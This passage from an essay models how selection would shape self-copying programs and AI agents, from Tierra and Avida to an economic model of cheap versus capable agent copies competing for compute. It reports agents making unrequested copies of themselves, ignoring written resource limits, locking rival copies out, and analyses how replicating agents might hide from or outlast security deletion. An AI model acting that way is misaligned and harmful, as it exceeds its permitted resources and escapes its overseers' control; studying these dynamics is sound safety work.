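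Given equal processor time, a parasite of 45 instructions should copy itself about 1.8 times as fast as a host of 80, but this advantage depends on host density. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from one to use its code. Their failed attempts count as errors, so the system deletes them sooner, and the hosts recover. Ray found that hosts and parasites could coexist indefinitely in cycles.

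Running a neighbor's code leaves it intact, so these parasites harmed their hosts only by competing for memory and processor time. Some hosts later evolved to interfere more directly, by capturing a parasite's processor and making it copy the host instead. This drove the parasites extinct.

More lengths of program also survived in Ray's runs when a parasite was present. When Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together under a rule favoring small programs, only the eight shortest remained after 30 million steps. When Ray repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

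Ray also did not fully control how processor time was shared. At the end of one long run, he found a program that had evolved a way to double its share.

### Paying programs for what they can do

In Tierra, a longer program gained processor time only if the rule for allocating it rewarded length. In Avida, which three researchers at the California Institute of Technology created in 1993, programs also get bonus processor time for completing computational tasks, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

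In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. Each population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 programs, whatever their length, and every new program replaced an existing one. A program received processor time in proportion to its length, as in Tierra with p at 1, multiplied by a reward for each logic problem it solved, from 2 for the easiest problems to 32 for the hardest. A program that solved all nine problems therefore got about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that solved none.

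The ancestor had 50 instructions and could solve none of the problems. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the most common program at the end had 83 instructions and solved all nine. If copying takes the same number of steps per instruction, the longer program takes about 1.7 times as long to copy. The reward for one easy problem would more than make up for that, even if longer programs were given no extra time.

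Rewards for simpler problems mattered more than the size of the largest reward. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine problems, 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to solve the hardest. When they rewarded only the hardest, none of 50 did, and the programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. The reward for solving it was still 32, but selection no longer favored the simpler abilities that a solution could build on.

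Copying errors also limited program length in Avida. In *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016) evolved 100 populations at each of six error rates. Programs grew longer and solved more problems when errors were rare. Halfway through, the researchers switched some populations from the lowest error rate to the highest, and the long programs began to shrink, while programs switched from the highest rate to the lowest began to grow.

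Whether a fixed limit on memory or numbers favors small programs or capable ones depends on how the system allots what is scarce. If a company gave every AI account the same free allowance of compute, the allowance would work much like Tierra's equal turns and favor agents that need little compute per copy. An agent that opened several accounts would resemble the program that doubled its share. Payment for completed work is closer to Avida, with the large difference that paid work can run out. In Avida, any number of programs can collect the reward for the same problem, although they all compete for the same total processor time.

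### When there is no limit

*A Self-Replication Basis For Designing Complex Agents* (Karimpanal, 2018) describes agents that were each a list of numbers. An agent could copy itself only if its list contained the prime numbers in order, starting with 2. Longer lists counted as more complex. Short lists came to far outnumber long ones, and without intervention no list grew beyond five numbers.

The simple agents, which had short lists, were common because they appeared first and longer lists arose only by lucky mutation, not because they won a competition. Correct lists of any length copied themselves under the same rule, and no shortage of food or space limited the population. One copy in five had a mutation, half of the mutations added to the list, and a randomly chosen number from 1 to 100 had a 1% chance of being the next prime. If each addition was a single number, only about one copy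 in 1,000 extended its parent's list correctly.

Karimpanal's population of self-copying agents grew so fast that the computer couldn't keep up. Karimpanal then removed the simpler agents whenever the total passed a million, and the program found all 25 primes below 100 in about a minute. Simple agents can therefore outnumber complex ones without having any advantage in crowded conditions.

### Birth cost and compute per agent

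John Stevenson's simulations included a limited food supply. Agents moved around a grid, gathered food that grew back, and starved if they ran out. In *Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model* (2022), Stevenson let fertility, age at first reproduction and the food a parent used for each birth evolve. He reports that selection pushed the population toward the fastest growth possible, with births that used as little food as possible. The agents had almost no reserves and short lives, their numbers fluctuated wildly, and populations often died out.

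This looks like r-selection in a place with a firm limit, probably because each crash left the survivors with plenty of food.

Stevenson then fixed those traits and let the agents' programs evolve instead. The programs could look for food, move and reproduce. In one run, a mutation replaced an instruction to reproduce with an instruction to move. The mutants bred less and foraged more, yet they displaced the type they came from, and the population fluctuated less wildly. Both results came from similar worlds with limited food, so the limit alone didn't determine whether selection favored faster or slower breeding.

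In Stevenson's *The Struggle for Existence: Time, Memory and Bloat* (2023), agents could run between one and six instructions per turn. With six, an agent could look in all four directions, move to the best food and reproduce in one turn. With one, the most successful programs usually didn't look; they reproduced when they could and moved at random. Populations survived at every level of compute, but the level affected how many agents they could sustain. As births required more resources, populations with less compute per agent fell further behind those with more.

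More capable agents can therefore raise K even when K is measured in agents instead of compute. But every agent in a run had the same amount of compute, and agents used up food by moving, not by running more instructions. The experiments don't show whether the benefit of having six instructions would outweigh the extra compute if those agents had to share a fixed supply with agents that used less.

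Selection removed instructions that wasted an agent's limited turn, except when births used no resources and reproduction always succeeded if there was room. Agents then bred and died within their first turn, in numbers well above what the food supply could normally sustain. Their programs filled up with instructions that never ran. These unused instructions took no compute, and they protected the working ones because a mutation was more likely to hit an unused instruction. When Stevenson changed the mutation rule to remove this protection, longer programs lost their advantage.

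### Language-model agents that copy too much

Tierra and Avida programs copy themselves because they are written to. A language-model agent may start copies because it judges that a task needs them, and it can misjudge how many it needs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models on tasks such as keeping an online service fast when many requests arrived at once. An agent could add copies of its own service, but nobody told it to. The table shows some results from ten trials per model.

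| Model | Trials in which it finished the task | Trials with more copies than needed | Copies made in all ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |

Qwen2.5-72B made 3.3 times as many copies as Claude Sonnet 4 to do the same job. Over half of the models tested strongly tended to make too many copies. These are older models, and ten trials give only a rough estimate of each one's rate, but the differences are large.

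Zhang and colleagues also told some agents not to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made more copies than it needed in 70% of trials. Because the limit was a written rule rather than a real shortage of machines, the trials tested obedience more than the effect of crowding.

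A lineage of agents with this habit might fill the available hardware sooner. But the extra copies in these tests were duplicates, and no inherited difference led any of them to leave more or fewer descendants. The tests therefore show how many copies agents make, but not whether selection would favor making so many.

### Agents that get in each other's way

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a test in which between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were accepted fell steeply as the number of agents rose. These agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared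 files and got most of their changes accepted.

This resembles density dependence, but in output per agent rather than births or deaths. It would affect population growth only if copies had to earn their running costs from the work they completed.

In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Sending more requests could help an individual agent get its job accepted, but it didn't increase the system's capacity.

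Some interference was deliberate. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks on a shared machine without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them and began to stop each other's programs and lock each other out. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability didn't reliably prevent conflict, since copies of the Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce. In this setting, the ability to seize a machine could matter more than using it efficiently, as with the usurper birds that evicted ordinary ones from their nest boxes.

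Copies of one model may interfere with each other more than different models would, because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch. In a separate project, Anthropic found that parallel agents worked well when each had its own failing test to fix. But when they all tried to get the Linux kernel to compile, they hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. If copies hinder their own lineage more than they hinder others, different lineages can coexist under the Lotka–Volterra equations, because a rare lineage meets less interference than a common one.

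Interference was less of a problem in work that divides easily. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the projects that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

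Anthropic's researchers chose how many agents to run, and an agent that got its way left no more copies than one that gave up. The tests measured interference within a single group of agents, with no selection over generations. Testing whether selection would favor agents that seize shared resources or agents that avoid conflict would require an experiment in which success determines how many copies each type leaves, as it does in Tierra and Avida.

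## Many cheap copies or few capable ones

Without an experiment in which language-model agents of different sizes compete over many generations, the case for many low-compute copies or for a few capable ones has to rest on argument.

Two plausible arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether selection favors many cheap copies of an AI agent or a few capable ones, and they can't both be right about the same population at the same time. The first is that agents cost little to copy, which leads to r-selection and therefore to small, disposable copies. The second is that compute and money are limited, so as the population becomes crowded, selection favors the copies that compete best, which are the capable ones.

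### Cheap copying and r-selection

*Personality Self-Replicators* is an essay about agents that copy only their text files and rent a model. One commenter expects such agents to be "very r-selected", making many copies rather than a few capable ones. The commenter thinks that as soon as a niche can support a few of these agents, they will fill it and all the neighboring niches to carrying capacity.

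These two predictions are hard to reconcile, because r-selection happens in populations far below their limit. Suppose the agents double every three days and a niche has room for 10,000. The descendants of one agent would fill it in 40 days. If the niche lasted a year, it would be crowded for 89% of that time. Using fewer resources per copy raises the growth rate, r, but a higher r also shortens the uncrowded period. By MacArthur and Wilson's definition, selection in a niche that fills quickly is mostly K-selection.

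The essayist asked whether the prediction rested on cheap reproduction, and guessed that K-strategists could live in the same environment but might come later. In reply, the commenter added a better reason, that today's agents are bad at holding on to money. By the commenter's estimate, a parent with 1 ether (a unit of cryptocurrency) to give its offspring could buy one child about 500 million tokens of model use, or 100 children about 5 million each. If a thief empties one child's wallet, the other 99 can carry on, as long as the same trick doesn't work on all of them.

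Here "r-selected" describes how a parent divides its resources among its young, as a sea turtle does when it lays a hundred eggs, not how crowded the population is, so the prediction could be true even in a full niche. Suppose each child has a 50% chance of losing its money before it can support itself. A parent with one rich child has half a surviving child on average, while a parent with a hundred poor ones has 50. If the same trick works on either all the children or none, the second parent's average is still 50, but half the time none of its children survive.

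The commenter's reasoning also works only if a child can find its first income with 5 million tokens. If it takes 20 million, all 100 children with 5 million fail, and the parent does best with 25 children that get 20 million each. Crowding probably raises the amount a child needs, because paid work is harder to find when many agents are looking for it. A niche that was filling up would then favor fewer, better-funded children. It wouldn't necessarily favor larger models, since a child could use the extra money to run a small model for longer.

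### Limits and capable copies

The argument for capable copies assumes that the best competitors are the most capable, which may not be true. A population that doubles in days will soon run short of something, and crowding then favors competitive ability unless losses are heavy enough to offset it. But when copies compete only by using up a shared resource, the type with the lowest R\* wins, and that may be the type that needs the least of that resource. A copy that fails at hard tasks but needs very little compute can outlast a more capable one that costs more to run than it earns.

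The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* tells a story in which frugality and ingenuity both succeed. Its agents begin with freelance programming jobs. Agent F uses few tokens, bids below the market rate and thrives. Agent G bids on more complex jobs, fails at them and runs out of money. Six months later, thousands of agents are competing for too few jobs, and some lineages start to die off. Agent H then gives up freelancing and builds its own software product, which takes a long time to make money but eventually makes its lineage very successful.

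The story fits the theory, though it is only an illustration and not evidence. Agent F's frugality helps when all the agents compete for the same jobs. Agent H succeeds by finding income that the other agents weren't competing for.

### Small and Large

A worked example makes it possible to test both arguments. Suppose there are two types of copy. A Small copy uses 1 unit of compute, earns $3 a day and costs $2 to start. A Large copy uses 20 units, earns $80 a day and costs $400 to start. Each copy spends all its profit on starting more copies of its own type. If the rent for a unit of compute is p dollars a day, the growth rates per day are

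Small: (3 − p)/2

Large: (80 − 20p)/400 = (4 − p)/20

| Rent per unit per day | Growth rate of Small | Growth rate of Large |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| $2.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $2.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| $3.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $3.50 | Loses money | 0.03 |
| $4.00 | Loses money | 0 |

At a rent of $1, a Small copy earns back its starting cost in one day and a Large copy takes almost a week, so Small grows much faster. But Large earns $4 from each unit of compute and Small only $3, so Large grows faster once the rent passes about $2.89. Large can break even at rents up to $4, and Small only up to $3.

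This depends heavily on how much Large earns. If it earned $50 a day instead of $80, it would break even at a rent of only $2.50. Small would then grow faster at any rent low enough for either type to make a profit, even though Large would still earn almost 17 times as much per copy.

The $80 figure corresponds to a β (the exponent for how quickly earnings rise with size) of about 1.1, and the $50 figure to about 0.94. The estimates from simulated businesses, which counted only model fees, were well below 1. The $80 figure is therefore too favorable to Large, unless each copy also ties up another scarce resource, such as starting capital.

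### From open expansion to scarce compute

Suppose there are a million units of compute, and the rent stays at $1 until copies are using all of them. If one copy of each type starts at the same time, Small copies fill the million units in about two weeks. By then there are eight Large copies, using 160 units in total. This early lead does not show that Small has won.

But the copies then have to bid against each other, and the rent rises to about $3, at which Small copies only just break even. Large copies still make $20 a day each, so their number grows by 5% a day. As they rent more compute, they push the rent a little higher, and Small copies shut down. After about 160 days, Large copies have half the compute. In the end, about 50,000 Large copies replace a million Small ones.

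So crowding does favor Large here, but slowly. If better models arrived every three months, the contest would change before it finished. If Large copies had already held 1% of the compute when it ran out, they would have reached half sooner, in 80 days.

The commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* also suggested that clumsy early agents might help by using up resources that a more capable agent could later have used to grow explosively. In this example they would help somewhat. Small copies push the rent from $1 to $3, which lengthens the doubling time of Large copies from 4.6 days to 14. To keep Large copies out entirely, Small copies would have to push the rent to $4, which they can't afford.

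### Scarce paid work

Now suppose compute stays at $1 a unit but paid work runs short. If all earnings fall by the same percentage, Small stops breaking even when they have fallen by two-thirds, and Large when they have fallen by three-quarters. Large again outlasts Small because it gets more work out of each unit of compute.

Earnings might not fall equally, however. Suppose Large copies earn their $80 from difficult jobs that Small copies can't do, and each could do only 15 times as many simple jobs as a Small copy. If Large copies competed for simple jobs, they would stop breaking even when the price of those jobs had fallen by 56%, well before Small copies did. Small copies would then keep the simple jobs and Large copies the difficult ones, so a glut of Small copies would lower the price of simple work without much affecting what Large copies earn.

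### Crashes and deletions

Heavy losses change the result even when compute is scarce. Suppose a security team deletes copies of both types at a rate of 0.1 per day. The Small population stops growing when the rent reaches $2.80, because its profits then cover only the replacement of deleted copies. Large copies cost $400 each to replace, so at the same rent they can add new ones at a rate of only 0.06 per day, and their numbers shrink. In this example, Small wins whenever the loss rate is above about 0.056 per day.

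The same threshold applies to sudden crashes because, as with types A and B, only the average matters. If each crash destroys nine-tenths of all copies, Small wins when crashes come more than once every 41 days. If each crash destroys half, Small wins when they come more than once about every 12 days.

This is the strongest case for disposable copies. It only requires a population that loses copies so often that replacing them with few resources matters more than using compute efficiently, even if the population isn't always sparse.

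It does require both types to lose copies at the same rate. If Large copies were better at hiding, and the team deleted them at only 0.04 per day, they would grow at 0.02 per day at a rent of $2.80 and take over. The commenter compares half-finished eradication to antibiotic resistance, and thinks the worst response would be to reduce the number of agents without eliminating them all. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also expects incomplete eradication to favor agents that are harder to remove. A cleanup favors clever copies if they can evade it, but if it hits all copies equally it favors those that are cheap to replace, so the survivors need not be the most capable agents.

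Some failures hit a whole lineage at once. If a million Small copies all rent the same model and its provider blocks them, their number gives them no protection. Lo and Zhao find that, when failures are shared, selection can favor a lineage with a mixture of behaviors over one whose members all behave alike. By the same logic, selection could favor a lineage with a mixture of sizes.

Suppose Small copies triple in a normal month, but one month in ten a failure leaves only 1% of them. Large copies grow by 20% every month and never fail. In the long run, a lineage of only Small copies grows about 1.7-fold a month, while one that starts each month with 80% of its resources in Small copies and 20% in Large ones grows about 2.1-fold.

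### Divided hardware and mixed lineages

So far, any copy could use any compute. Now suppose 300,000 of the million units are in data centers and the other 700,000 are in household devices with 4 units each. A Large copy needs 20 units in one place, so it can't use the household devices. The household devices end up with 700,000 Small copies and a rent of $3, and the data centers with 15,000 Large copies and a rent of $4.

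In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, its author likewise expects some niches to stay open to agents that copy only text but closed to heavier ones that carry their own weights. An agent that copies only text can still rent a very large model, so this isn't quite the same as a contest between Small and Large.

A single lineage may also do best by running copies of both sizes. Suppose it can rent up to 1,000 units of compute at $1 each and has $5,600 to spend on starting copies.

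| Copies | Starting cost | Compute used | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Small | $2,000 | 1,000 units | $2,000 |
| 14 Large | $5,600 | 280 units | $840 |
| 800 Small and 10 Large | $5,600 | 1,000 units | $2,200 |

The mixture earns the most because it uses up both the money and the compute. With $20,000 to spend, the lineage would earn even more, $3,000 a day, from 50 Large copies and no Small ones. A growing lineage might therefore start with Small copies, move to a mixture and end with Large copies as money became less scarce than compute.

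This fits a theorem by Vallier, which implies that the best mixture contains no more types than there are limits in force. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two surviving types will differ as much as the planners and workers Vallier expects, and Vallier's worked example doesn't show such a mixture. The planner in that example earns more than the other types both per dollar and per unit of capacity, so planners alone would do best unless the leftover budget was too small to buy another planner.

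### Colonizers and competitors

Small and Large can also coexist on identical machines if one is better at reaching empty machines and the other at taking over occupied ones. Suppose there are 1,000 servers, each with room for one Large copy or a group of 20 Small ones. Each group of Small copies would start one new group a day on another server, and each Large copy would start 0.15 new copies a day, if all the other servers were empty. Small copies can settle only on empty servers, but a Large copy can also replace a group of Small ones. Security staff clear a fraction of the servers every day. The table shows where the numbers settle.

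| Servers cleared per day | Servers with a Large copy | Servers with Small copies | Empty servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 933 | 0 | 67 |
| 5% | 667 | 183 | 150 |
| 10% | 333 | 517 | 150 |
| 20% | 0 | 800 | 200 |

Both types persist if the staff clear between about 2% and 15% of the servers a day. Small copies survive by reaching cleared servers first, and Large copies later take many of those servers from them. Ecologists call this a competition–colonization trade-off. In the same way, weeds can persist in a forest because fires keep creating clearings, even though trees eventually shade them out of each one.

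This supports the essay author's guess that K-strategists might come later, and it means they need not replace the colonizers permanently. But this holds only because copies compete separately on each server. If all copies rented from one market at one price, a cleared server would give Small copies no special opportunity, and one type would drive out the other.

### Doubts about natural selection

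In most of these cases, selection acts on an inherited difference in size. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet the three conditions for selection, partly because users' different needs will lead to many different agents.

Hendrycks defines inheritance so broadly that even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developers reuse an older model's data and design. Hendrycks concludes from the conditions for natural selection, which include inheritance, that competition will tend to favor selfish agents. The argument is about behavior, but selection on size would need the same conditions.

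Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet these minimal conditions but doubt that much follows from this. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that some populations fit Darwin's theory much better than others. Most computer viruses fit it poorly, because they multiply at different rates but don't mutate.

One difficulty is that copying errors would supply little variation. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate for DNA in complex cells of at most about one in ten billion letters per generation. If computers got single bits wrong at that rate, a 50-kilobyte text file would change in only about one copy in 25,000, and the change would usually be a useless typo. This objection is serious for agents that are exact duplicates, but much weaker for agents that rewrite their own instructions.

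Size can also change in one jump. An agent that rents its model could switch from a small one to a large one by editing the line that names the model, and switch back the next day. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change largely through designed leaps like this, whereas Darwinian evolution mostly takes small steps. They also point out that improvements can pass between unrelated lineages. If Large copies adopted a token-saving trick that originated in a Small lineage, the trick would spread without helping that lineage.

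Their main objection is that people may be choosing which AI systems get copied, in which case people's preferences matter most. They compare AI development to dog breeding. Many dogs are docile because people wanted docile dogs and controlled which ones reproduced. Similarly, a company might run a few large copies because they are easier to supervise, even if many small ones would earn more.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. But Boudry and Friederich write that even then, intelligent agents might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

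The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have replied to this argument, saying that the situation looks more like an ecosystem than a farm when anyone can copy and modify open models and agent templates. Boudry answers in his essay that this is still breeding, done by thousands of people with different tastes. Dog breeding was also uncoordinated, and it produced many kinds of dog.

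The objection about deliberate choice is stronger against predictions of selfishness than against predictions about size. People who run agents for profit can breed for obedience, but they will still tend to shut down agents that cost more than they earn. Rent would then determine whether Small or Large agents survive, much as it would among feral agents. An agent trying to grow as fast as possible could also choose by rent, starting Small copies when it was below $2.89 and Large ones when it was above. The change from Small to Large might then take much less than 160 days, because a lineage of Small copies could save money and start Large ones directly.

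Planning could also change the outcome. At a rent of $2, Small copies grow five times as fast as Large ones, but an agent that expected the rent to pass $3 within weeks might start Large copies early and accept slower growth. A lineage might also stop copying before rent eliminated its profits, though this would help only if its rivals limited their copying too. We can't predict these choices from growth rates alone, because they depend on what the agent or its owner wants.
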